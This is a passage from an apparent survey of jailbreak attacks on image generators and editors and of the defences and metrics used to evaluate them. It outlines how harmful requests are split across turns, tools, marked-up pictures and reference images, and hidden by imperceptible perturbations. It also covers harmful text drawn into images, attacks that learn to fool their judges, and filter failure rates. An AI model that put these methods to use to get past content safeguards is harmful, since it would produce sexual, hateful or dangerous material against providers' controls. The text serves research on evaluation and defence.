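When a single prompt contains the whole request, a defence doesn't need to remember earlier prompts. Deng and Chen tried summarising DACA's long prompts before filtering them, hoping that a shorter version would reveal the harm, but more than 95% of the summaries still passed. A summary of harmless descriptions is usually harmless too, so the filter has to infer what the descriptions would look like as a picture.

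Wang and colleagues tested a defence in which the model had to describe the picture it was about to make and decide whether it was safe before drawing anything. They tried it on 40 edit sequences that had worked on all four services. Asking only for a description stopped 26% of them on average, and almost none on the two OpenAI models. Asking only for a decision stopped 94%, and asking for both stopped 97%.

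This is a promising result from a small test. The attack wasn't adapted to get around the new instruction, and the researchers didn't measure how often the instruction would block harmless edits. The instruction also makes the model write a description before every picture, which they acknowledge is inefficient.

Inception tests a more direct way to check a conversation. Its memory scanner runs OpenAI's moderation tool on whatever the memory is about to send to the generator, in addition to the usual checks of the latest message and the finished picture. The paper also tests a defence in which a model captions the finished picture and a text filter checks the caption. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

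| Safeguards | 100 requests | 30 requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text and image filters | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Both filters and the memory scanner | 27.7% | 21.3% |
| Both filters and the caption check | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Text filter and caption check, without the image filter | 41.7% | 36.0% |

The memory scanner had access to the accumulated request and still missed most of the successful attacks. According to the researchers, this is because Inception replaces a sensitive thing with fragments describing its colour, material or shape, and putting the fragments side by side doesn't restore its name. A moderation tool that looks for harmful meaning in text can therefore miss the attack even if it stores every part of the request. Wang and colleagues' defence had an easier task because the final wording of a slogan is simple to reconstruct from the edits.

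A filter that checks the finished picture doesn't need to reconstruct the request from its parts. In tests with the 30 requests, Inception succeeded 45.3% of the time on average against text filters alone and 34.6% against image filters alone. Using both together lowered the rate only slightly, to 33.6%. The best single filter was LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks pictures, which reduced the rate to 22.7%. That is about as good as OpenAI's two filters with the memory scanner, although 30 requests are too few to rank the two reliably.

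An image checker that examines one picture at a time can't catch a hateful story told over several panels that are each harmless. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* recommends monitoring the conversation while the user creates the story, then checking the complete story on websites that receive it later.

The defences' false alarm rates are largely unknown. The Inception researchers measured them only for perplexity filtering, which did poorly when they split harmless requests the same way as harmful ones. Honest users also build pictures over many turns, so a service can't treat a request as suspicious just because it is spread across a conversation. The memory scanner adds another moderation check to each turn, but the researchers reported neither the delay this caused nor how many harmless conversations it blocked.

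To catch harm spread over several tools, a safeguard would need access to the user's request, the planned sequence of steps and the final picture. Chen and colleagues tested only defences that work on the prompt. On GenArtist, a perplexity filter left OrchJail's success rate unchanged at 72.63%. SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes the majority result, reduced it only to 69–71% and multiplies the computation needed.

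*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a study of AI agents in general, describes two defences that do consider the sequence. MAGE keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant events and uses it to assess each action before the agent takes it. TRACE compresses a long history so that a safety check can process it. Both need extra components alongside the agent. A simpler defence might be enough for an image agent, such as one check of the plan before any tool runs and another of the final picture, but the OrchJail experiments included neither check.

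## Hiding harm in pictures and in the text drawn inside them

A user can also move the harmful part of a request out of the written prompt. Putting it in a picture for the service to edit or imitate mainly gets past prompt filters. The user can also have the generator draw harmful text, which mainly gets past image checkers. For example, an innocent-looking picture of a whiteboard can contain a page of harmful instructions.

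### Instructions marked on a picture

Some image-editing models can follow instructions that a user draws on the picture, such as a circle around an object with an arrow and a short note. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this feature to attack seven editors, using marked pictures with no text prompt. Their test set, IESBench, contains 1,054 such pictures in 15 risk categories, ranging from violations of one person's rights to risks to society.

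The paper's "attack success rate" counts every request that the editor didn't refuse, which makes it a bypass rate. A second measure counts only those requests where the edit also worked and a judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored it at least 4 out of 5 for harm. The table shows both for the four commercial editors.

| Editor | Not refused | Valid and seriously harmful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 97.5% | 73.8% |
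| Seedream 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 70.3% | 52.0% |

The judge seems reliable overall. In a sample of edits from all seven editors, it rated 75.0% as valid and seriously harmful, compared with 75.1% for human judges.

To measure the effect of the markings, Hou and colleagues repeated a fifth of the requests in ordinary text. Putting the instructions in the picture instead of the text raised the share of seriously harmful edits from 44.9% to 71.2% for Nano Banana Pro and from 42.0% to 54.1% for GPT Image 1.5. It made almost no difference for Seedream and Qwen-Image-Edit, which rarely refused the text versions either and sometimes misunderstood the markings. Visual instructions therefore help an attacker most against editors that have reasonably good text safeguards and understand pictures well.

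The image editors had different weak points. For example, GPT Image 1.5 accepted 95.7% of requests to tamper with copyright marks, while Nano Banana Pro accepted 41.3%.

The researchers also tested a defence on a downloadable version of Qwen-Image-Edit, which already contains a vision-language model. Before each edit, they asked that model whether the result would be safe. The share of seriously harmful edits fell from 90.3% to 61.7%. The defence was less effective against fabricated or misleading information, which may take up-to-date knowledge to recognise.

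### Requests divided between text and pictures

In *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (October 2026), Ye, Fan and colleagues divided each request between the text and a second picture. Neither contains the whole request, and the harmful part appears as images instead of words, so the editor has to combine the text and pictures to work out what the user wants. They tested 766 requests in three forms. The table shows how often each form led to a valid and seriously harmful edit.

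| Editor | All in text | Written on the picture | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 50.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.1% | 61.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 16.0% | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 43.2% | 61.4% | 62.0% |

Most of the increase came from moving the request from the text into the picture. GPT Image 2 had by far the best protection against text requests but lost most of this advantage when the instructions were in the picture.

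Dividing the request made much more difference to one defence, which extracts any writing from the pictures and gives it to a text classifier along with the prompt. It rejected 78.2% of the requests written on the picture but only 4.1% of the divided ones, which contained almost no writing to extract.

A better defence made a vision-language model work out the complete edit before judging it. This rejected 93.1% of the divided requests, but also 89 of 100 harmless requests in the same format. A more lenient rule accepted 60 of the harmless requests but stopped only 66.8% of the harmful ones. Neither setting would suit a service whose customers regularly supply reference pictures.

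### Changes too small to notice

A picture can also carry a request that no person would notice. The attacker makes small changes to the picture's colours that mislead the image encoder, which converts an input picture into numbers for the generator.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, applied this to IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a diffusion model use a picture as a prompt, for example to imitate its style. Let f be the image encoder, x an ordinary picture and x_p a prohibited one. The attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

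minimise distance(f(x′), f(x_p)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The constraint limits how much any single colour value can change, in most of these experiments to about 3% of its range. The altered picture looks like x to a person, but the generator works from f(x′) and produces roughly what it would have produced if the user had supplied the prohibited picture. The attacker needs access only to the encoder, and IP-Adapter uses publicly available encoders.

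The researchers worried about what they call a hijacking attack, in which the user is a victim. An attacker posts altered copies of popular pictures online. Someone downloads one, perhaps a famous painting, and asks an image generation service to imitate its style. The service returns a sexual picture, and the user blames the company. The researchers tested whether the altered pictures work, but not how many people would download them.

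The attack produced nudity more often when the user gave the picture more weight relative to the text. With altered pictures, an automatic detector found nudity in 2.2% to 20.5% of outputs from five generators at a weight of 0.25, and in 57.3% to 83.1% at 0.75. Unaltered pictures led to nudity no more than 2% of the time at any weight. The attack also worked on a virtual fitting room, which shows a person wearing a chosen garment. Altered pictures of clothes led to nudity 56.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the originals.

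Blocking the output doesn't fully solve this problem, because an honest user still gets no picture. Concept erasure reduced the nudity but didn't restore the picture the user wanted. Chen and colleagues had more success when they replaced the image encoder with one trained to give nearly the same result for a picture and a slightly altered copy. The generator then produced less nudity and followed the original picture more closely. However, the new encoder represented ordinary pictures slightly differently from the old one, and other kinds of alteration might still work against it.

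*AnyBreak* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) uses altered pictures for an ordinary jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. The method alters a picture so that several public encoders represent it similarly to a prohibited one, both as a whole and in parts. The user then submits the altered picture with a harmless text prompt. Preparing the picture doesn't require querying the target.

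| Target | No image checker | Image checker | Image checker, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (inpainting) | 84.5% | 2.8% | 46.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (inpainting) | 85.4% | 6.0% | 49.3% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 61.8% | 3.3% | 29.2% |

The first two targets are versions of Stable Diffusion that fill in a marked area of a picture, and the third edits pictures according to written instructions. Stable Diffusion's original image checker, though old and simple, stopped nearly all the attacks. But the attack succeeded up to about half the time once the researchers adapted it to this type of checker. Adding random noise to the input picture to disrupt such small changes did little to protect the two Stable Diffusion models.

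AnyBreak tested three old, openly available models, so its results are limited evidence about current commercial editors, despite the word "any" in its subtitle. The alterations may also contribute less to the success rates than it appears. The starting pictures came from a collection of suggestive photographs, and the main results don't include a success rate for the unaltered versions. In a preliminary test with a simpler method, reducing the permitted change to an eighth of its original size lowered the success rate only from 60% to 46%.

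### Harmless pictures with harmless captions

The other way to avoid the safeguards is to put the harm in text that the generator draws inside the picture. The words can be harmless by themselves and become harmful only when combined with the picture. For example, a sign about getting rid of pests is harmless in a picture of a kitchen but harmful in a picture of immigrants.

In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied pictures in which the scene and the text are harmless separately but harmful together. "Pragmatic" refers to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics concerned with how meaning depends on context. The researchers had GPT-4 write prompts for pictures containing a sign, removed any in which the scene or the sign was harmful on its own, and kept the most harmful tenth of the rest. This left 1,400 prompts about hate, physical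 harm, fraud and pornography.

Success rates on nine models ranged from 7.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion steered away from harmful content, to 69.1% for the open model OpenDalle. The rate for DALL·E 3 was 68.2%, excluding the 23% of requests that OpenAI's safeguards blocked, or about 52% if those count as failures. These figures are rough because GPT-4o, which judged the pictures, matched human labels on only 74.3% of a sample of 482.

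Models that drew text better tended to produce more harmful combinations. DALL·E 3 drew about half of the text fragments correctly, compared with 3.3% for Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion's low rate of harmful combinations may therefore be due more to poor spelling than to its safety features. The text didn't have to be perfect, because many misspelled signs were still understandable. DALL·E 3 got the entire wording right only 8.6% of the time.

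Existing filters were almost useless against these prompts. The researchers tested prompt filters on a set in which a fifth of the prompts were harmful, so a filter that blocked nothing would be right 80% of the time. OpenAI's moderation tool had the best result in any category, at 80.3%. Image classifiers did at most about five percentage points better than blocking everything or nothing. Even OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was right only 71% of the time when given worked examples. A prompt filter has to work out what the sign would mean in the finished scene before it can recognise the harm.

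The commercial services tested had little protection either. Midjourney accepted all 44 hate prompts in a small test, and about 24% of its pictures were harmful. Leonardo.Ai rejected 11% of the requests, but about 40% of the pictures it produced were harmful.

### Words that affect the rest of the scene

Words intended only for a sign can also change what the generator draws around it. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports this effect in a study of two commercial and four open models. A user normally describes the scene and the wording of the sign in the same prompt. The generator processes both together, so the meaning of the sign can affect other parts of the picture, such as a person's pose.

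This can defeat a language model that rewrites prompts to make them safer. The model may tone down the description of the scene but copy the sign's wording exactly, because the user asked for that. An image checker should have a better chance of catching the result, since the harm appears in the scene itself.

The researchers also tested a partial remedy on the open generator FLUX.2. Early in the drawing process, they reduced the influence of the sign's wording on the rest of the image. This made harmful leakage less common and left the lettering largely intact.

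### Harmful documents in picture form

A generator that draws text well can also produce an entire harmful document, such as a set of instructions or a fraudulent notice. In these attacks the model composes the harmful text itself, as a chatbot would, and draws it into the picture.

In *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues call this an inscriptive jailbreak. Their attack, Etch, uses language models to place a request in an innocent setting where people would expect to find writing. A vision-language model then examines the picture and suggests up to two rounds of changes. They tested Etch on seven current models with 50 requests from AdvBench.

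| Model | Plain request | Etch |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 34% | 82% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 34% | 76% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26% | 70% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen-Image | 32% | 62% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 24% | 44% |
| GPT Image 1 | 26% | 42% |

The models often drew harmful text in response to plain requests, and Etch raised the success rate by 16 to 48 percentage points. On a second set of 100 requests, Etch succeeded 53% to 91% of the time, compared with 19% to 28% for plain requests. GPT-4o judged the pictures, and its verdicts matched those of three human volunteers 92.5% of the time.

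On the AdvBench requests, older attacks designed to produce prohibited scenes did only slightly better than asking directly. DACA succeeded 26% to 40% of the time and SneakyPrompt 28% to 38%. Such attacks give the generator no guidance on producing clear, detailed writing.

TYPO, an attack that Xie and colleagues published in July 2026 along with their comparison of text and image requests, did even better. It uses a language model to reword a request and vary how the document looks, and keeps the combinations that work best. TYPO succeeded 91% to 97% of the time on GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, averaging 2.4 queries to the image model per request.

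Like TYPO, AutoDAN-Turbo can exploit this weakness. This attack, which other researchers had developed for chatbots, succeeded 73% to 90% of the time on the same four models.

TYPO's search stops when its judge, GPT-5, gives a picture the score that counts as a success in the results, so the judge's mistakes can inflate the success rate. These mistakes are probably too rare to change the overall findings, since a manual review agreed with the judge more than 95% of the time.

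The success rate fell to between 57% and 83% when prompts developed on one model were used unchanged on another. GPT-Image-2 was the most resistant to prompts developed on other models, which worked 57% to 68% of the time. Prompts developed on GPT-Image-2 worked 73% to 81% of the time on the other three models.

### Why image checkers miss harmful writing

Most image checkers look for harmful scenes, such as nudity or blood. A checker that can't read text will miss dangerous instructions written on a whiteboard, because only the meaning of the words makes the image harmful.

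Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, measured this weakness using pictures with offensive words in them, made by five generators. They compared two checkers designed for scenes against a method that extracts the text from the picture and passes it to an offensive-language classifier. The table shows the share of pictures each method detected.

| Generator | MHSC | Stable Diffusion's checker | Text extraction and classifier |
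|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

Stable Diffusion's checker did better than MHSC, although it wasn't designed to recognise writing. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the checker's CLIP model, which can detect some of the meaning of a word drawn in a picture.

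Extracting the text worked best, especially with FLUX, which draws the clearest text. The classifier recognised all the offensive words when it received them as ordinary text, so the misses came from the pictures. A small spelling error can make the classifier miss a word that a person still recognises.

Reading the words in a picture also doesn't reveal what they mean in context. The researchers give the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease in a picture of a hospital but can be a sexual remark about Asian people in another picture. A checker that reads only the words can't distinguish the two meanings. It would have the same problem with the harmless signs in harmless scenes that Liu and colleagues studied.

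Deliberate disguises make the text in a picture harder for defences to read. Xie and colleagues tested TYPO against five defences on GPT-Image-2. A word list let through 95% of the attacks, a perplexity filter 96% and an image filter based on CLIP 95%. Q16, which covers a broader range of harmful content, let through 78% and wrongly blocked 7% of harmless pictures. The fifth defence, which reads the text in the picture, caught most pictures with a plain layout but let through up to 81% of those with an unusual layout, even though people could still read them.

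Using a vision-language model as the checker is not enough if that model concentrates on scenes. On Nano Banana Pro, adding LlavaGuard reduced Etch's success rate only from 68% to 65%. Checking the prompt with Llama Guard 2, a language-model filter, reduced the rate on Qwen-Image only from 71% to 69%.

Ying and colleagues had more success with a filter that uses Gemini 3 Flash to infer what the user really wants before the image is generated. It blocked 64 of 100 Etch prompts and only 4 of 200 harmless texts. But the harmless texts were ordinary picture captions and exam questions. Honest requests for posters, notices or safety leaflets would be a harder test because they resemble Etch's prompts much more closely.

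## What the reported success rates measure

Published success rates for attacks on image generators range from almost 0% to more than 90%, even for the same model. The table shows five results for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

| Attack | Requests | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | Mostly nudity | A classifier flagged the one picture per prompt | 0% or 13% |
| SneakyPrompt | Mostly nudity | A classifier flagged the one picture per prompt | 4% or 9% |
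| FGD-Jail | Mostly nudity | A classifier flagged the one picture per prompt | 22% |
| Requests divided between text and a second picture | Harmful edits | The edit was valid and seriously harmful | 62.1% |
| TYPO | Harmful text | GPT-5 scored one of several pictures at least 4 out of 5 for harm | At least 91% |

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but studies differ in what they count as an attempt and in who or what decides that it succeeded. They also request different content and test systems with different safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these differences undermine many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a study of attacks on text models, adds that nobody can observe harmfulness directly. Each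 study has to choose a test for it, and different tests can give different rates.

### One picture or several

Suppose a prompt has a probability p of producing a violation each time someone submits it. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one violation in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds with 7% of its pictures would then succeed with about 64% of its prompts if it made 14 attempts at each, roughly the number of queries MIND needed on SDXL. The number of attempts can therefore explain much of the difference between a low rate and a high one.

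In practice, extra attempts help less than the formula predicts. The table applies it to four results from earlier studies.

| Attack and generator | One picture | Several pictures | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.5% | 83.4% (four) | 98.9% |
| MacPrompt, sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 56% | 96% (five) | 98.4% |
| MacPrompt, violent prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 72% (five) | 93.4% |
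| JANUS, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with two filters | 12.40% | 43.15% (eight) | 65.3% |

This is probably because some prompts work nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating one that rarely works achieves little. For the same reason, nobody can reliably convert a success rate for several pictures into a rate for one.

An attack can also improve its prompt between attempts. Ying and colleagues' Etch attack, designed to produce harmful text, succeeded 52% of the time on Nano Banana Pro and 59% on Qwen-Image without feedback. Up to two rounds of changes raised these rates to 68% and 71%.

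Retries raise the success rate least when the first attempt usually works. *DMN* (2026) describes an attack on chatbots that needs several harmful pictures as ingredients. GPT Image 1 and Google's Nano Banana produced these pictures more than 90% of the time on the first attempt. With retries, the success rate on one of the two request sets rose above 99%. These figures may be closer to bypass rates than attack success rates, since the paper interprets them as a sign that the generators treat the requests as safe.

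### Requests that succeed without a disguise

A high success rate is weak evidence that a disguise works if the plain request would have succeeded too. *PC²* (2026), a study of politically controversial pictures, found that Nano Banana Pro produced a picture for 76.67% of the undisguised prompts. The attack raised this to 85.42%, an increase of 8.75 percentage points. All of the increase came from prompts built around objects, where the rate rose from 66.12% to 83.47%. The rate for prompts built around phrases stayed at 87.39%.

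The success rate of undisguised requests depends heavily on the service. In the tests of harmful text in *TYPO* (2026), for example, about 30% of these requests succeeded on Seedream 5.0 Lite but none did on GPT-Image-2.

The success rate also depends on the filter, even if the generator stays the same. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) tested the same undisguised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several different filters. On average, 2% led to risky pictures with a word list, 19% with a text classifier and 67% with an image classifier. The image classifier let through only 14% of explicit pornography but 94% of political metaphors. An attack that disguised political metaphors would therefore have a high success rate against that classifier even if the disguise did nothing.

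### Five attacks in the same test

*JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues, removed many of these differences by testing five attacks under the same conditions. It used 400 harmful prompts in categories such as violence, sexual content and hate. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, a classifier checked the pictures, and GPT-4o judged whether the pictures that got through were harmful. People then verified the results. The table shows the rates for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

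| Attack | Passed both safeguards | Harmful according to GPT-4o | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% |

DACA got 228 of the 400 prompts past the safeguards, but only 33 of them produced harmful pictures. PGJ got 207 through, and 23 produced harmful pictures. Their bypass rates were seven or eight times that of SneakyPrompt, which got only 28 prompts through, but all three methods had about the same attack success rate. DACA and PGJ both describe things in harmless terms, and the generator often drew something harmless.

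The results on six other generators were similar. DACA and PGJ passed about half the time or slightly more, and no attack had a success rate above 8.25% on any generator. The same attacks had much higher rates in their original studies, where the filters were usually weaker.

For SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the bypass rate and the attack success rate are identical on all seven generators, which would mean that every picture that got through was harmful. That is hard to believe for SneakyPrompt, because GPT-4o classified only 30% of its Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures as matching the original request, and in Li and colleagues' experiments most of the SneakyPrompt prompts that passed a filter produced harmless pictures. Jin and colleagues may have counted a bypass for these three attacks only if the picture was also harmful. If so, the attacks' true bypass rates are higher than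 reported, and the contrast with DACA and PGJ is smaller.

The human check lowered the rates by at most half a percentage point, or two prompts, so GPT-4o was rarely wrong when it flagged a picture as harmful. The human rate was never higher than GPT-4o's, which suggests that people reviewed only the pictures GPT-4o had flagged. If so, they could not have found violations that GPT-4o missed.

### Prompts with the wrong labels

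Many studies take their test prompts from existing collections, and some of those prompts aren't harmful. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of 4,703 supposedly inappropriate prompts. The labellers classed 36.3% as safe or irrelevant to image safety. Another 35.1% concerned copyright, a category missing from the original labels. The share labelled as sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. Of the 8,797 prompts that the researchers pooled from several sources, 36.8% were also safe or irrelevant.

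Harmless prompts in a test set tend to raise the bypass rate, because a good filter should let them through, and to lower the attack success rate, because they ask for nothing prohibited. A study that uses I2P without relabelling it can therefore make an attack seem better at evading filters and worse at producing harmful pictures than it is. However, the researchers relabelled the prompts based on their text, and a prompt that sounds harmless can still lead to an unsafe picture.

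### Checking the judges against people

Most studies rely on automatic judges, and *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed check of them. The researchers work for White Circle, a Paris company that sells software for checking the inputs and outputs of AI models, according to Fortune (2026). Team members labelled about 1,300 generated pictures as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit violations, and only explicit violations counted as successes.

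Precision and recall measure how well an automatic judge matches these labels. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the judge flags. The table shows precision, then recall, for pictures from searches for female nudity.

| Source of the pictures | NudeNet | InternVL2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
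| Nano Banana 2 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 0.91 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Leonardo.ai | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.76 |

People labelled 53 of the 189 pictures in the DALL·E 3 sample as explicit. NudeNet, a detector of naked body parts, found about 4 of the 53. InternVL2, a vision-language model, found about 42 but also flagged about 78 of the 136 other pictures. A study that used NudeNet on these pictures would greatly underestimate the success rate, and one that used InternVL2 would report more than twice the actual rate.

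Both judges did much better on pictures from Leonardo.ai, the most permissive of the four services. A judge that works well on a permissive service may therefore fail on a strict one, probably because the violations that get past strict safeguards are less obvious.

Gemini did better partly because the researchers had written detailed criteria for it and adjusted them after finding mistakes in pilot runs. The sample may also favour Gemini, because the researchers used its scores to choose pictures for the main nudity set and included extra high-scoring ones. Violations that Gemini scored low are probably underrepresented, which would make its recall look better than it is.

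Even with a good judge, the success rate depends heavily on the threshold for counting a picture as a violation. In a set of 582 pictures, people found 216 explicit violations. On its scale from 0 to 1, Gemini would flag about 260 pictures with a threshold of 0.7, but only about 90 with a threshold of 0.8, nearly all of them correctly. The choice of threshold could therefore change the success rate by a factor of almost three.

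A newer or more careful model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-4.1 refused to assess 242 of the 582 pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error for 261. Counting refusals as "not harmful" would make the reported success rate too low. At the 0.7 threshold, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about nearly every picture it flagged but found only 30% of the violations. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives separate results for each judge and category, which is a useful way to handle this uncertainty.

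People also disagree about how to label images. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity but only 0.24 to 0.38 for hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence. For example, one person may see a red liquid as blood and another may see it as paint. An automatic judge can't closely match human labels that are this uncertain.

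### When an attack learns to fool its judge

A weak judge inflates the success rate more if the attack also uses it for feedback, because the attack can learn to produce harmless pictures that the judge wrongly classifies as violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this with three attacks that train a language model to write prompts.

The first attack, Curiosity, had a success rate of 100% according to the classifier it trained with and 0% according to Gemini. For the tested version of FGPI, the rate fell from 73.3% to 6.7% of prompts. The third attack, RPG-RT, succeeded on DALL·E 3 with 17 of 33 prompts (52%) according to NudeNet, but Gemini found 3 violations in 990 pictures (0.3%).

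The fall from 52% to 0.3% is partly due to a switch from counting prompts to counting pictures. The three violations came from at most three of the 33 prompts, so the comparable figure is at most 9%. The fall is still large, but much smaller than it first appears. The FGPI result also depends on what is counted, at 6.7% of prompts but only 2.9% of pictures.

Training with Gemini as the judge raised Curiosity's success rate from 0% to 13.0% of pictures, FGPI's from 2.9% to 8.3% and RPG-RT's from 0.3% to 1.7%. But Curiosity and FGPI had trained on an open generator with a lenient moderation setting. When the researchers made that setting stricter and left the generator unchanged, both rates fell to 0%. A success rate therefore applies to a particular configuration, and changing one moderation setting can reduce it to zero.

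### Older attacks on DALL·E 3

Kharlapenko and colleagues also repeated three attacks that don't train a model. They first confirmed that their versions worked on the open generators used in the original studies, then tried them on DALL·E 3.

| Attack | Open generator, original study | Open generator, repeated | DALL·E 3, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% |
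| MacPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The PGJ paper had reported a bypass rate of 72% on DALL·E 3, and the MacPrompt paper a success rate of 65%. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute the high figures in the field mainly to unreliable judges, attacks that exploit those judges, and starting prompts that already worked. But unreliable judges can't explain these three results, because the rate on DALL·E 3 was 0% under both the attacks' own judges and human review.

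Other differences are more likely causes. OpenAI may have strengthened DALL·E 3's safeguards after the original tests. The new tests also covered only nudity, whereas PGJ's original prompts included easier categories such as discrimination. The attacks themselves also differed from the originals. PGJ's original prompts were unavailable, and GPT-4, which had rewritten them, now refused. The researchers used a different language model for both PGJ and MacPrompt, and rebuilt MacPrompt from its description. They call their reproductions "best effort" and can't guarantee that each attack is as strong as the original.

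Several other attacks also did badly. GhostPrompt had a 0% success rate on DALL·E 3, according to Gemini. Published prompts from DREAM succeeded 0.8% of the time on DALL·E 3 and never on GPT-Image-2. A version of JANUS also failed on DALL·E 3, a result close to its originally reported success rate of 3.39%.

An attack with a 0% success rate in a test may still work occasionally. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how small tests leave a wide range of possible rates for rare events. SneakyPrompt's test set had about 200 prompts. If all 200 failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. This would rule out anything close to the original success rates, but a service with millions of users could still have many violations.

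### RISE's own success rates

RISE is also the name of the researchers' own attack. A language model writes general strategies for disguising requests, and the attack generates prompts from them. It keeps and varies the strategies whose prompts produce the highest-scoring pictures, then uses the best ones unchanged to write more prompts.

RISE requests three pictures for each prompt and counts the prompt as a success if at least one picture is a violation. The table shows the results for nudity after the search finished.

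| Service | Flagged by Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% |

A rate of 3.27% means that about one prompt in 31 succeeds (1 ÷ 0.0327 ≈ 30.6). With three pictures per prompt, that is about 92 pictures for each successful prompt. Pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so a successful prompt may produce more than one violation.

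These rates exclude the search for strategies, which used 2,500 pictures per service, compared with 1,500 in the final stage. During the search, people confirmed violations for only 5.16% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 5.72% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.52% on GPT-Image-2. Over both stages together, the rates were about 8.2%, 7.1% and 2.2%. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore need about 138 pictures per success on GPT-Image-2, and one who already had a good strategy would need fewer.

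The researchers give no confidence intervals for these results. If the 1,500 pictures in the final stage came from about 500 prompts, the 95% interval for GPT-Image-2 would be roughly 2% to 5%. The uncertainty is larger than that because many prompts came from the same few strategies.

For most results outside nudity, the researchers did not review every flagged picture. They checked a sample to estimate Gemini's precision and multiplied the flagged rate by it:

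adjusted rate = flagged rate × precision

Gemini judged that 54.9% of prompts for graphic violence had succeeded on Nano Banana 2. The adjusted rate was 20.9%, which implies that people considered about 38% (20.9 ÷ 54.9) of the flagged pictures explicit violations.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
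| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |

Most of these rates are higher than the same service's rate for nudity, and the services rank differently in each category. DALL·E 3 had the highest rate of the three for nudity and by far the lowest for self-injury. The comparison is only approximate, because the researchers used a different language model to write the self-injury and violence prompts for DALL·E 3, and some runs were shorter. For hate and suicide on the two newer services, one person labelled the samples, each of which had only 30 pictures above the threshold.

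The correction also removes pictures that Gemini flagged wrongly but doesn't add violations that Gemini missed. Gemini's recall for violence on Nano Banana 2 was 0.75, so the true rate may be closer to 28% (20.9 ÷ 0.75) than 21%. The nudity rates probably have the same problem, since people appear to have confirmed only pictures that Gemini had already flagged.

The annotators belonged to the research team and had no detailed instructions, so outsiders might have judged the results differently. White Circle also has a commercial interest, because evidence that large companies' safeguards fail could help it sell its own. That interest would favour high success rates for RISE, but the human review roughly halved the rate on DALL·E 3. The conclusion that older attacks no longer work needs more independent confirmation, because it makes RISE look better by comparison.

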